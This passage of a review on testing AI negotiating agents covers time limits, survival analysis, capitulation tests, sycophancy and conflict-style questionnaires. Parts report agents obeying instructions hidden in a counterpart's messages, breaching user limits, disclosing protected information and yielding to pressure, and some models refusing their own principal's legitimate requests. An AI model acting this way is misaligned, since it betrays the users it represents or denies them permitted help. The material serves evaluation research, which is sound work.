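| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 6.7 | 93 | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 7.7 | 48 | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.8 | 99 | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 3.3 | 153 | 0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 | 141 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
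| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 1.9 | 49 | 0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.7 | 216 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 3.2 | 142 | 0% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 2.9 | 208 | 0% | 0% |

Showing the time left raised the deal rate in nine of the ten configurations, but only five of the increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the differences are more useful as a warning about the method than as a description of current models.

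The six configurations that averaged fewer than 3.5 messages closed less than 4% of negotiations in either condition. The other four closed 27% to 72% when they could see the time left. Sehgal and colleagues recognise that GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B spent so long reasoning that they had little time to bargain. They suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures may instead reflect weak negotiating ability, but its long messages are at least as likely a cause. With reasoning off, its messages averaged 208 words, or 83 seconds of speaking time, which left room for about three. GPT-5.1 wrote even longer messages and did almost as badly. Limiting the number of messages instead of the time would show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 can negotiate when long messages don't reduce their chances to bargain.

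A wordy agent can seem firmer than it is under a time limit. Evaluators who want to measure firmness should limit the number of rounds instead of the time, unless the agent will have a time limit in actual use.

Sehgal and colleagues also tried a harder scenario, hiring an animator for a start-up. GPT-5.1-chat-latest made no deals when it was told only the time limit, and with the countdown it reached deals in 3% to 5% of negotiations at the three longest limits. Because deals were so rare in this scenario, almost all the evidence comes from one other scenario. The study didn't test people, so it can't show whether human negotiators who hear the limit only once would do better.

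### When acceptances take longer than refusals

Some systems limit the time for each reply. If an agent takes longer to produce an acceptance than a refusal, a tight limit cuts off more acceptances than refusals and makes the agent look firmer than it is. No bargaining experiment has established that this happens, but Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, found the pattern in a simpler task. Claude Haiku 5.5 read measurements of simulated laboratory samples and accepted or rejected each one, and a late answer counted as a rejection.

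The prompts allowed 60 seconds. Barazandeh and colleagues recorded when each answer arrived, then calculated what would have happened under shorter limits. When the model could reason before answering ("thinking" mode), the median time was 4.61 seconds for acceptances and 1.99 seconds for rejections. Within 2.1 seconds, 19.5% of acceptances had arrived, compared with 51.4% of rejections. A repeat with 300 new samples gave similar figures. With thinking off, both kinds of answer took about one second.

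The model accepted 231 of the 1,200 samples, or 19%, but only 45 of those acceptances arrived within 2.1 seconds. Counting late answers as rejections therefore cuts the acceptance rate to about 4%. Dropping the late answers leaves 45 acceptances among 543 answers, or 8%. Neither method gives the true rate, because the late answers differ from the ones that arrived on time.

The model accepted 63% of the samples on which it used more than 400 thinking tokens (units of text), and 9% of those on which it used none. The comparison is observational, and Barazandeh and colleagues note that harder decisions may call for more thinking. In bargaining, longer reasoning could also be associated with rejection, since an agent that turns down an offer usually has to write a counter-offer, which may take longer than accepting.

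An evaluator can check whether a response limit would cut off some kinds of response more than others by running a pilot without one and comparing how long acceptances, counter-offers and exits take. If the times differ, the limit in the main test should be longer than nearly all of them. Running more negotiations at once could also raise an agent's impasse rate, because slower responses are more likely to miss the limit. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B on a single processor from 8 to 56, the share of thinking-mode answers that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79% to 1%.

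### Running the same pairs under several limits

An evaluator can measure how many impasses the round limit causes by running the same pairs of agents, with the same walk-away points, under limits of, say, 10, 20 and 40 rounds. If the impasse rate is 40% with 10 rounds but 12% with either 20 or 40, the 10-round limit caused most of the original impasses.

Researchers should use a pilot to set the shortest round limit, since theory may underestimate how many rounds agents take. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with an equilibrium prediction of 1.25, partly because they haggled over price after largely settling the quantity. A two-round limit would have cut off many deals, even though it exceeds the predicted length.

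Every prompt should give the number of rounds left and nothing else about time. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), once an offer has been made, the prompts from turn 6 onward include the instruction "CONVERGE toward a deal!" and add that any deal above the agent's reservation value is better than none. If agents in such a test concede faster after turn 6, the instruction may be the reason.

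Statisticians call an observation censored if it stops before the event of interest has happened. Unfinished negotiations are censored because the evaluator knows that there was no deal within ten rounds, but not whether there would have been one in round 12. They still provide information about the rounds that took place. The chance of agreement in any round is the number of deals in that round divided by the number of negotiations still running when it began. Here is one way the 100 invented negotiations could have unfolded, with rounds grouped in pairs.

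| Rounds | Still running at the start | Deals | Exits | Chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 100 | 5 | 0 | 5% |
| 3–4 | 95 | 10 | 2 | 11% |
| 5–6 | 83 | 14 | 3 | 17% |
| 7–8 | 66 | 15 | 3 | 23% |
| 9–10 | 48 | 16 | 2 | 33% |
| Unfinished | 30 | | | |

The chance of a deal was still rising when the rounds ran out, so many of the 30 unfinished negotiations would probably have succeeded with more time. If there had been no deals after round 6, it would be reasonable to count most of the unfinished negotiations as impasses.

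The rise could also be a response to the deadline. Repeating the test with 20 rounds would show which explanation is right. If the chance of a deal again reaches 33% in rounds 9 and 10, the agents were converging anyway. If it stays low until rounds 19 and 20, they were responding to the deadline.

An agent that has walked out will not agree later, so exits are not censored. A standard survival analysis that treated the ten exits as unfinished negotiations would estimate a 64% chance of a deal by round 10, when the actual share was 60%. Plotting deals and exits as separate running totals avoids this error.

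The cost of delay needs its own test because it puts a different kind of pressure on an agent than a deadline does. Under a deadline alone, a deal in round 9 is worth as much as the same deal in round 1. If each round after the first costs the client $200, the deal in round 9 is worth $1,600 less. An evaluator can test limits of 10 and 20 rounds, each with delay costs of $0 and $200 per round. An agent that responds to the cost should settle earlier when delay costs $200, under both limits, while one that responds only to the deadline should settle near the end of each limit. An agent whose offers follow the same path in all four conditions is rigid with respect to time.

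The payoff rule in the prompt should include the cost of delay. Telling an agent that it is patient or in a hurry is a different treatment and can shift the split by itself. Experimenters can also vary the counterpart's time pressure separately, as Zhang and colleagues do in their test.

### Who makes the last offer

When both sides know which offer is last, whoever makes it has an advantage. Suppose the seller of the house makes the first offer, the two sides alternate, and the rules allow ten offers with no penalty for delay. The buyer makes the tenth offer, and the seller can only accept or refuse it. If both care only about money, the buyer can offer $225,001, and the seller should accept because a gain of $1 is better than nothing. With eleven offers, the seller makes the last one and can ask $234,999, so in theory one extra offer moves the price by almost the whole $10,000 surplus.

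People respond to such changes, but far less than the theory predicts. Gneezy and colleagues tested 96 people in a game in which a proposer can offer a responder up to 24 of 25 tokens. If the responder refuses an offer, the proposer must either raise it by at least one token or end the game, which leaves both with nothing.

Without a deadline, the responder should in theory get 24 tokens, because the proposer always does better by raising the offer than by ending the game with nothing. A deadline lets the proposer wait until the last moment and offer a single token, leaving no time for a better offer.

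| Condition | Predicted offer | Average accepted offer | Games ending in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 24 | 13.3 | 87% |
| Three-minute deadline | 1 | 11.5 | 80% |
| One-minute deadline | 1 | 10.5 | 78% |

The deadline moved the split two or three tokens toward the proposer, compared with a predicted 23, and coincided with fewer agreements. An agent's results near a deadline could likewise reflect its position in the order of offers as well as its firmness.

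With an even number of offers, the side that opens never makes the last one. Researchers then cannot separate the advantage of going first from the disadvantage of not going last, even if they run every combination of role and opener equally often. Half the negotiations should therefore allow an odd number of offers, such as 11 instead of 10.

Reports should also give separate figures for moves in the final round, because an agent may reasonably refuse a small gain in round 2 and accept the same gain at the end. An agent that holds out for nine rounds and accepts $227,000 in the tenth is firm but not rigid.

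Another way to remove the known final turn is to end the negotiation at random, for example with a 5% chance after each round. Without a deal, the negotiation then lasts 20 rounds on average, and neither side can plan to make the last offer. The agents still have a reason to settle early, because each round of delay carries a 5% risk of losing the deal, which works like a discount factor of 0.95 in Rubinstein's game.

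## Telling capitulation from strategic compromise

A seller agent that cuts its price from $234,000 to $232,000 may be responding sensibly to a deadline, or it may have given in to a rude message. The two cases differ in what triggered the concession, which the record of offers doesn't show. A strategic compromise responds to a change in the bargaining situation, such as a better offer, new information, an improvement in the other party's outside option or the passage of time. Capitulation responds to insistence, flattery, claimed authority or displeasure that changes none of these.

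Whether a concession is strategic or a capitulation depends on what prompted it, not on its size. Cutting the asking price by $5,000 after the client's only other buyer withdraws can be strategic, while cutting it by $200 after the buyer says "come on, be reasonable" is capitulation. An agent can also capitulate without accepting a losing deal, by giving way while the price is still far above its walk-away point.

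Threats and factual claims are harder to classify. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) defines capitulation as conceding the principal's stated position under social or time pressure, and it counts ultimatums as pressure. But "take it or leave it" is useful information if the buyer really will leave. In the paper's example, a car's owner sets a minimum of $12,000, and the agent accepts $11,500 after the buyer mentions two other cars to see that afternoon. That is a mistake because the price is below the minimum, and it would have been a mistake even if the buyer had asked politely. If the buyer had offered $12,500 with the same ultimatum, accepting might have been the best move.

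Claimed limits on authority raise the same problem. "My bank won't let me go above $228,000" would matter if it were true, but a buyer who can pay $235,000 can easily write the same thing. An agent should therefore give the bare claim little weight and a letter from the bank much more. A test should count credible threats and documented claims as changes to the economics of the deal, and empty ones as changes in language only.

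### Changing the words and the economics separately

To find out what triggers an agent's concessions, an evaluator can run a negotiation up to a chosen round, copy it, and change one thing in the copy. The evaluator does this once with the counterpart's wording and once with the economics, keeping everything else the same each time. The evaluator then compares the agent's next offer in the original and the copy, because later offers are also affected by other differences that develop between the two conversations.

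Zhang and colleagues' scripted counterpart is nearly suitable for testing capitulation, since each of its messages has an assigned tone (positive, neutral or tense) and posture (conceding, holding or pressing) that cannot affect its price. However, the posture depends partly on the counterpart's hidden stance and how late it is in the negotiation, so an agent can reasonably learn something from it. A test for capitulation should choose both at random.

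In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a similar comparison for decisions such as financial recommendations. They work out the right choice from clean evidence, add manipulative content, and check whether the agent still makes that choice. In their financial scenarios, GPT-5.5 changed its recommendations after seeing fabricated endorsements and urgent language, even though it had information about how much cash the users needed to keep available. To measure capitulation, it is better to compare the agent's own answers with and without the added content, because an agent that chooses wrongly both times has poor judgement but hasn't capitulated.

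In this invented example, the seller agent last asked $234,000 for the house, and the buyer has just repeated an offer of $227,000. The buyer's message either states the offer plainly or adds insistence and displeasure. Separately, the client tells the agent in a private note either that another buyer has offered $229,000 or that there is no other buyer. The table gives the average cut in the agent's next asking price.

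| | Plain message | Pressing message |
|---|---|---|
| Another buyer has offered $229,000 | $400 | $1,600 |
| No other buyer | $1,000 | $2,200 |

The agent cuts its price by $600 more when it has no other buyer, whichever message it receives. This is a strategic response to a weaker position. It cuts its price by $1,200 more, twice that amount, when it receives the pressing message, whether or not it has another buyer. Since that message changes the tone but nothing about the sale, this is evidence of capitulation.

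A purely strategic agent would cut $400 with another buyer and $1,000 without one, whatever the wording. An agent that cut $1,000 in all four cells would ignore both its leverage and the pressure. An agent could also respond to leverage in the wrong direction. In the study by Shah and colleagues, the models' concessions peaked higher when their position was strong than when it was weak.

Two plain messages with different phrasing will also produce slightly different offers, so the test needs a second plain version as a baseline. The effect of pressure should clearly exceed the difference between the two plain versions. If next offers have a standard deviation of $1,500 and a correlation of 0.5 within pairs, 71 pairs are enough to detect a $500 effect with the usual 80% power.

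### When anger is a warning

Anger is the hardest case, because an angry buyer may be about to leave. Suppose the seller has no other buyer and would gain $6,000 by selling at the asking price of $231,000. The buyer will either pay that price or walk away.

| Buyer | Seller's move | Chance the buyer leaves | Seller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Holds at $231,000 | 10% | $5,400 |
| Calm | Cuts to $230,000 | 5% | $4,750 |
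| Angry | Holds at $231,000 | 40% | $3,600 |
| Angry | Cuts to $230,000 | 20% | $4,000 |

With these invented figures, the seller should hold the price with the calm buyer and concede to the angry one. But if the angry buyer had a 40% chance of leaving whatever the seller did, the price cut would lower the expected gain to $3,000. Anger justifies a concession only if it makes the buyer sufficiently less likely to leave.

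In *Deal Me Maybe*, angry buyers were more likely to leave than neutral buyers. They rejected the deal in 87% of negotiations, compared with 57%, and reached agreement in only 0.39%, compared with 15%. Sellers cut their prices about twice as fast for angry buyers, by 12.7% of the list price per round compared with 6.3%. The total cuts probably differed much less, because negotiations with angry buyers were shorter, averaging 6.1 turns compared with 10.6.

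These concessions almost never led to a deal. Half the cases had no agreement range, but even if every deal with an angry buyer came from the other half, fewer than 1% of the angry-buyer cases in that half would have ended in agreement. The experiment doesn't isolate how sellers respond to angry words, because the main prompt also told angry buyers to respond firmly. Deal rates were similar when the prompt named only the emotion, but telling a buyer to be angry may still change how it acts as well as how it sounds. The models are also old, and include GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

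A buyer's anger can warn the selling agent that the buyer may leave. An evaluator can remove that warning by ruling that the buyer cannot leave before the last round, and telling the agent so. If the agent still concedes more to an angry buyer, it is capitulating. In a second version of the test, angry buyers leave more often unless the seller concedes, and the agent is told how much more often. A sensible agent would concede more to angry buyers only in the second version.

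When the seller has an outside offer of $229,000, losing this buyer costs less, so an agent that treats the buyer's displeasure as a warning should react to it less. The invented agent in the first table cut its price by an extra $1,200 whether or not it had another buyer, which points to capitulation.

### Pressure on agents acting for users

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, varied a counterpart's language while keeping its economic behaviour fixed. In Liu's test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, 17 open-weight models negotiated for simulated users over refunds, rent, salaries and used goods. In one case, a patient owes a hospital $5,450. The agent may agree to pay up to $2,650 on its own, must ask before agreeing to anything between $2,650 and $3,600, and must never agree to more.

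Liu's main measure, faithful success, requires the agent to reach the correct outcome without any breach. The correct outcome is a deal within the user's instructions if one is possible, and no deal otherwise. Breaches include agreeing to terms beyond the user's limit, taking a step without the required approval, and revealing the limit or other protected information. A deal does not guarantee faithful success, since 48% of all agreements involved a breach.

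Each of the 17 models faced 205 situations, each with seven versions of the counterpart. Four versions differed from the cooperative counterpart only in wording and made concessions on the same schedule. Two others changed the economics. The table shows averages across the models, with changes in percentage points relative to the cooperative counterpart.

| Counterpart's tactic | What it changes | Faithful success | Change in success | Change in breaches |
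|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Comparison case | 38% | | |
| False urgency | Words | 37% | 0 | +1 |
| False authority | Words | 38% | +1 | 0 |
| Requests for private information | Words | 35% | −3 | +4 |
| Instructions hidden in messages | Words | 25% | −12 | +16 |
| Low offers and slow concessions | Economics | 30% | −7 | +6 |
| Stonewalling | Economics | 29% | −9 | +3 |

Urgency and claimed authority had no detectable effect on either measure. Four of the models succeeded less than 10% of the time even with the cooperative counterpart, so their rates had little room to fall. But the rates barely changed even for the five models that succeeded more than half the time with that counterpart. Those five averaged 70% with it, 69% under urgency and 71% under claimed authority. Low offers reduced their average to 60% and stonewalling to 50%.

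When an institution refused to move, the agent could always escalate the dispute, but agents did so in only 56% of these cases. Some of the failures therefore came from not using an available remedy, so the drop under stonewalling isn't necessarily a sign of softness.

The result for urgency also does not show that the agents held their price, because Liu did not measure the next offer. The urgent counterpart claimed that its offer would soon expire, but the offer kept improving. An agent that accepted early would still count as successful if the terms were within its instructions, even if waiting would have saved the user hundreds of dollars. Comparing the surplus under each tactic would reveal this kind of capitulation, but the published comparison covers only success, breaches and disclosures of the limit.

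Pressure can also make an agent reveal information, such as its user's limit, instead of lowering its price. In Liu's test, a scripted counterpart that learns the limit offers exactly that amount and doesn't move from it. Liu added a sentence disclosing the limit to the first messages of two models. On a scale from 0 at the limit to 1 at the best achievable deal, their results fell by about 0.3 in negotiations that ended in a deal whether or not the sentence was added. Real counterparts may exploit a disclosure less than this script does, but a test for capitulation should still record what an agent discloses as well as its next offer.

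Telling an agent to resist pressure can make it too firm. Liu gave one model, Qwen3.5-9B, a set of rules that Li and Shi wrote, including one to treat urgency and emotional appeals as negotiating tactics. The model then obeyed hidden instructions in 10% of the relevant cases instead of 57%. But its agreement rate fell from 59% to 26%, and its faithful success rate fell from 30% to 23%. Evaluators who add such instructions should therefore repeat the economic half of the test to check that the agent still responds to better offers.

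### Giving ground without pressure

Agents also make concessions without getting anything in return when nobody is pressing them. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery and warranty. Each side had private priorities, and in some conditions one or both sides also received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations, scored from 0 at the walk-away point to 1 for an ideal deal.

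| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The agents understood the information, since by the middle of the negotiation informed buyers' written reasoning identified the seller's priorities correctly more than 70% of the time. Yet when only the seller had the list of the other side's priorities, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, but the seller's loss is only about 1.7, so the loss could be due to chance. The conditions may also have differed in which negotiations failed. Still, there is no sign that knowing the buyer's priorities helped the seller.

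When agents moved toward what they thought the other side wanted, they usually gained little or nothing on their own priorities in the same offer. When the buyer and seller preferred different options for features such as the model or warranty, the buyer got its preference in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. Requiring agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer didn't make the deals more efficient. When both sides were informed, this requirement coincided with a rise in failed negotiations from 13% to 20%.

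Across 123 deals for the same type of car, the final price was much more strongly related to the first price proposed than to either side's priorities. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* interprets this as agents adjusting from the first number they see instead of working out which trades suit them. That is plausible, but the experiment did not assign opening prices at random. An agent that opens high may also hold out for longer, which would produce the same relationship. Replacing the first price with a random one would test whether the number itself matters.

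These unrewarded concessions aren't capitulation, because they didn't require pressure. In the two-by-two test, an agent like this would make large cuts in every cell, including the one with a plain message and another buyer. An evaluator should therefore look at the overall size of the cuts as well as the differences between cells. The prompts' instruction to converge on a deal may also have contributed to the concessions.

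### Does training for approval make agents yield?

One popular explanation for capitulation is sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with the people they talk to. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A sycophantic negotiating agent might agree with whoever is writing to it, even an opponent.

Li and Shi call capitulation "adversarial sycophancy" and describe training on human ratings as the root cause of disloyalty in agents, but their own results fit that claim poorly. They tested whether 13 models protected a principal's interests while still following the principal's legitimate requests. Three models did badly almost entirely because they refused too often, including requests from their own principal. These models were presumably also trained on human ratings, so such training does not make every model tend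 to give in. The results also differed between releases from the same developer, with Qwen3-32B among the selective models and Qwen3.5-27B among those that refused too often.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* is more cautious. It suggests that training for agreeableness may be one reason agents concede early and settle for even splits, but acknowledges that its experiments do not test this. They tested whether formal rules improve negotiation. Two Llama models divided two goods that each side valued differently, in free conversation, under a structured protocol, or under the same protocol with software checking each message. Each condition had 30 negotiations.

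The structured protocol raised the agreement rate to 100% for both models, and the checks made the results less variable. In free conversation, successful deals achieved about 75% of the best possible joint value, which is what splitting each good equally would give. An even split could mean that the agents were trying to please each other, considered equality fair, or failed to notice that trading one good for the other would benefit both. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because no condition changed the models' training or put them under verbal pressure.

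A direct test would run the two-by-two comparison on the same model before and after its training on human ratings. If that training causes capitulation, it should increase the effect of pressing language but leave the response to leverage much the same. Most evaluators can't access the earlier version, but they can present some of the counterpart's messages as if they came from the user and others as quotes from an outside party. If the agent yields more to the first kind, that would suggest a habit of pleasing users is involved.

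### Yielding when an answer is hard to check

The best recent evidence on when models yield comes from question answering. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight models 200 questions and then had a scripted user push a particular answer or position three times. On questions with a known answer, the user always pushed a wrong one. The figures below show how often models with reasoning switched off had adopted the user's position by the end.

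| Type of question | Adopted the user's position |
|---|---|
| Well-established facts | 1.3% |
| Puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Puzzles where refuting the user takes 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Personal choices with no correct answer | 77.0% |

Much of the yielding came from models that didn't know the answer. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the problem and 35.5% when they could not. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with two of the models, Claude-Sonnet-5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, at their maximum reasoning setting. Neither adopted a wrong answer in any of the roughly 1,200 conversations about puzzles and equations.

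The style of pressure hardly mattered. Simple repetition persuaded the models 15.0% of the time, slightly more than false arguments (12.9%) or emotional appeals (13.2%). In bargaining tests, even a "plain" message that restates an offer may therefore put some pressure on the agent. Testers could measure that effect by adding a condition in which the counterpart submits its offer without any message.

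There are several reasons to doubt that these results on questions apply directly to bargaining. If they did, an agent would protect its walk-away point well and give way readily above it, because it can easily check whether $224,000 is below that point but not whether $229,000 is the best price it can get.

A model that cannot solve a puzzle may reasonably defer to a confident user, since confidence is some evidence of knowledge. A buyer's insistence on $227,000 is much weaker evidence that it can't pay more, because it benefits from a low price either way. The user in the question-answering test is also the person the model is supposed to help, and endorsing someone's personal choice can be helpful. In bargaining, the agent faces an opponent and takes its instructions from someone else. Yang and colleagues used no such instructions, and the models lost nothing by giving in.

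More reasoning may not help with prices as it did with puzzles. Maximum reasoning reduced Claude-Sonnet-5's endorsement of personal choices from 44% to 25%, but left GPT-5.6-Luna's at about 90%. Settling on a fair price is partly like solving a puzzle, because an agent can calculate its gain, but it is also like making a personal choice, because no calculation shows exactly when to stop conceding. Running the two-by-two test at several reasoning settings would show whether reasoning makes an agent less sensitive to pressure, more sensitive to leverage, or both.

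## Using conflict-style questionnaires on AI agents

Psychologists have long used questionnaires to classify how people handle conflict, and researchers now apply the same categories to language models. A questionnaire takes minutes, which is less work than running hundreds of negotiations. The scores do not measure firmness, but they are easy to misread that way, especially because one category is called "compromising".

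### Two concerns and five styles

The categories belong to the dual-concern model, best known from the work of psychologists Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin in the 1980s. The model has two axes: how much a party cares about its own outcome and how much it cares about the other side's. In *Developing a Forced-Choice Measure of Conflict-Handling Behavior*, Kilmann and Thomas (1977) had already defined five styles using these axes, which they called assertiveness and cooperativeness.

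| Style | Concern for own outcome | Concern for the other's | What a seller of the house might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | High | Low | Hold at $234,000 |
| Accommodating | Low | High | Accept $226,000 to please the buyer |
| Avoiding | Low | Low | Put off replying |
| Collaborating | High | High | Cut the price in return for an early moving date |
| Compromising | Medium | Medium | Propose the midpoint of the two latest offers |

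The style closest to low firmness is accommodating, not compromising. A seller who proposes an even split at $230,000 and then refuses $229,000 has chosen a compromise and is holding to it firmly. Pruitt and Rubin did not count compromising as a separate strategy, but saw it as half-hearted problem solving or as yielding by both sides.

An agent can collaborate only when there is a second issue to trade. In the earlier example, the early moving date was worth $3,000 more to the seller than it cost the buyer. Including it raises the surplus from $10,000 to $13,000, so each side could gain $6,500 instead of $5,000. A price-only test cannot show whether an agent would look for such a trade or split the difference.

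### How the questionnaires work

The Thomas-Kilmann instrument consists of 30 pairs of statements. Respondents choose the statement in each pair that better describes their behaviour. In UNLV's *Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument (Variant)*, for example, one pair contrasts being firm in pursuing one's goals with soothing the other person's feelings. Each of the five conflict styles is paired with each of the other four three times, so it appears 12 times. A style's score is the number of times the respondent chooses its statement.

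The five scores always add up to 30. A respondent who chooses competing all 12 times leaves 18 points for the other four styles, none of which can score more than 9. If the five scores vary equally across a group of respondents, the average correlation between two styles must be −0.25, whatever the respondents are like.

Forced-choice scores therefore cannot rank agents by firmness. Suppose one agent would rate competing 4 out of 5 and every other style 5, while a second would rate competing 2 and every other style 1. If both always choose the style they rate higher, the first agent scores 0 for competing and the second scores 12, although the first endorses competing more strongly. Kilmann and Thomas intended their scores to show which styles a person uses more than others, because how often someone uses a style also depends on how much conflict they meet.

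In two other common instruments, respondents rate statements on a five-point scale instead. The Rahim Organizational Conflict Inventory (ROCI-II) has 28 statements about conflicts at work, and the Dutch Test for Conflict Handling has 20, four for each style. A style's score is the average or total of its ratings, so a respondent can score high on several styles at once. Researchers can therefore compare levels between agents, but an agent that agrees with every statement will score high on every style.

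Statements that sound admirable also tend to get higher ratings. Kilmann and Thomas tried to prevent this by pairing statements that a group of students had rated as almost equally desirable. In a later sample, desirability explained only 4% of the variation in how often people chose one statement over its partner, compared with an average of over 80% of the variation in answers to three earlier questionnaires.

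The pairing worked less well for individuals. People who described themselves favourably on other tests still scored higher on collaborating, and Kilmann and Thomas found it especially hard to write collaborating statements that sounded less desirable. This weakness could be worse for language models because developers train them to give answers that people approve of.

Published reports convert the raw scores to percentiles. *Technical Brief for the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument* (Johnson, Thompson and Anderson, 2024) describes an American comparison group of 8,000 employed adults. A manager can use a percentile to see how she compares with other workers, but for a model the raw scores are clearer.

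The same brief reports results from people who took translated versions twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between their two scores ranged from 0.15 for collaborating in Simplified Chinese to 0.81 for competing in Swedish. A model's answers in one language may likewise be a poor guide to its answers in another.

### Giving a questionnaire to a model

The first step is to state the agent's role and what is at stake. Otherwise, a model may answer as an assistant helping a user rather than as a seller bargaining with a buyer. The simplest solution is to add the questionnaire to the neutral house-sale prompt from the bargaining test. Repeating the questions with a larger or smaller possible gain shows whether the answers depend on the stakes.

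The evaluator then needs repeated runs that vary the presentation. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) describes a procedure with a standard prompt, several independent runs and versions in Chinese and English, but every run keeps the items in their original order. Such repeats measure how much a model's answers vary by chance, but cannot show whether the answers depend on the order of the items.

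Swapping the two statements within each pair matters even more. In the Thomas-Kilmann instrument, each style's statements appear about equally often in first and second place, so a model that always picks the first statement would score about 6 on every style and seem balanced. Swapping the statements would reveal this bias, because the model would then choose the other statement in every pair.

Versions of the questionnaire are available online, so a model may have learned which answer belongs to which style. Rewording the items also guards against this. A new item could read "I keep my price even if the buyer is disappointed". However, rewording can make one statement in a pair sound more desirable than the other, so people should rate the desirability of the new statements before the evaluator uses them. Presenting each of the 30 pairs in five wordings and both orders produces 300 answers.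 Asking for each answer in a fresh conversation prevents earlier choices from influencing later ones.

Finally, the evaluator runs the bargaining test on the same model with the same role and instructions. Before seeing the results, the evaluator should write down a specific prediction based on each style score.

| Style score | What a high score should predict |
|---|---|
| Competing | Higher opening demands and a smaller share conceded |
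| Accommodating | A lower acceptance threshold |
| Avoiding | More deliberate exits or postponed decisions |
| Collaborating | More joint value when there are two issues |
| Compromising | More offers near the midpoint of the two latest offers |

### Models that nearly always collaborate

Researchers can also classify a model's answers to open questions instead of giving it a questionnaire. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) turned Indonesian news stories into 1,834 dilemmas, each with four possible responses. Five Indonesians answered each dilemma, and GPT-4o-mini assigned every response to one of the five conflict styles. In a further test, models answered in their own words without the options, and GPT-4o-mini classified those answers too.

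Most models gave collaborating answers a large majority of the time, often more than 75%. The tendency was strongest in models such as GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-Max. Two smaller models adapted to the region, SeaLLMs-v3-7B and Sahabatai, gave more avoiding and competing answers. People also favoured collaborating, but their answers were spread more evenly over the five styles.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and people. The human answers appear to come from the multiple-choice version, where the four options covered only four of the five styles in 92.3% of the dilemmas. People could choose collaborating only when it was one of the options, while models could write a collaborating answer to any dilemma.

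When GPT-5.4 had the same four options as the human respondents and no added guidance, its answer matched that of 51.5% of them on average. Always picking the most popular answer would have matched 61.6%. Supryadi and colleagues did not publish the models' styles in this version, though comparing those would have been fairer.

The open-ended prompt may also have contributed, because it could reasonably be read as a request for consensus. It instructed models to answer as citizens who practise Pancasila, Indonesia's five founding principles, which include national unity and democracy through deliberation. The classifier may also have labelled any answer that mentioned dialogue as collaborating, and Supryadi and colleagues report no human check of its labels for the open answers.

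Even if the 75% figure is accurate, it is little evidence of how firmly a model bargains. A model can easily propose a solution that satisfies everyone when it does not have to work out the terms. A seller agent can promise to "find a price that works for both of us" and then either hold at $234,000 or accept $226,000.

### Comparing models with people in a dispute

Two studies went further by having models act out a dispute. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 conversations between people with 250 conversations for each of four models, in which the model talked to a copy of itself. In the scenario, a buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes that the seller sent the wrong one. The buyer and seller have both posted angry reviews, and they negotiate over a refund, the reviews and apologies.

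The prompts described each copy's personality with 15 adjectives, chosen so that the mix of personalities resembled that of the human participants. The last column below gives the average difference between the two sides' scores.

| Negotiators | Average rounds | Walked away | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.5 | 13% | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3 | 0% | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.6 | 53% | 13.5 |
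| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 | 22% | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.3 | 18% | 25.1 |

These models are now out of date, but the results show that a negotiator's style can be a misleading guide to whether it will walk away. Kwon and colleagues sorted the participants' remarks into types such as proposals, threats and appeals to rules. Claude never walked away, while people did so 13% of the time, even though its mix of remarks was the closest to the human mix. Claude was also the angriest, averaging about 0.65 on an automated scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for people, so its tone wrongly suggested that it would walk out often.

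Kwon and colleagues suggest that Gemini's small score difference may reflect overly balanced outcomes. The difference may also be small because Gemini abandoned more than half of its negotiations. If those count as a difference of zero, the average difference in the rest was about 29 points.

In a second study, *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used the same dispute and the same human conversations to test whether a personality prompt affects a model the way personality affects people. They ran 500 conversations with GPT-4o mini and 250 each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then used regressions to relate each side's results to its own personality traits and its partner's.

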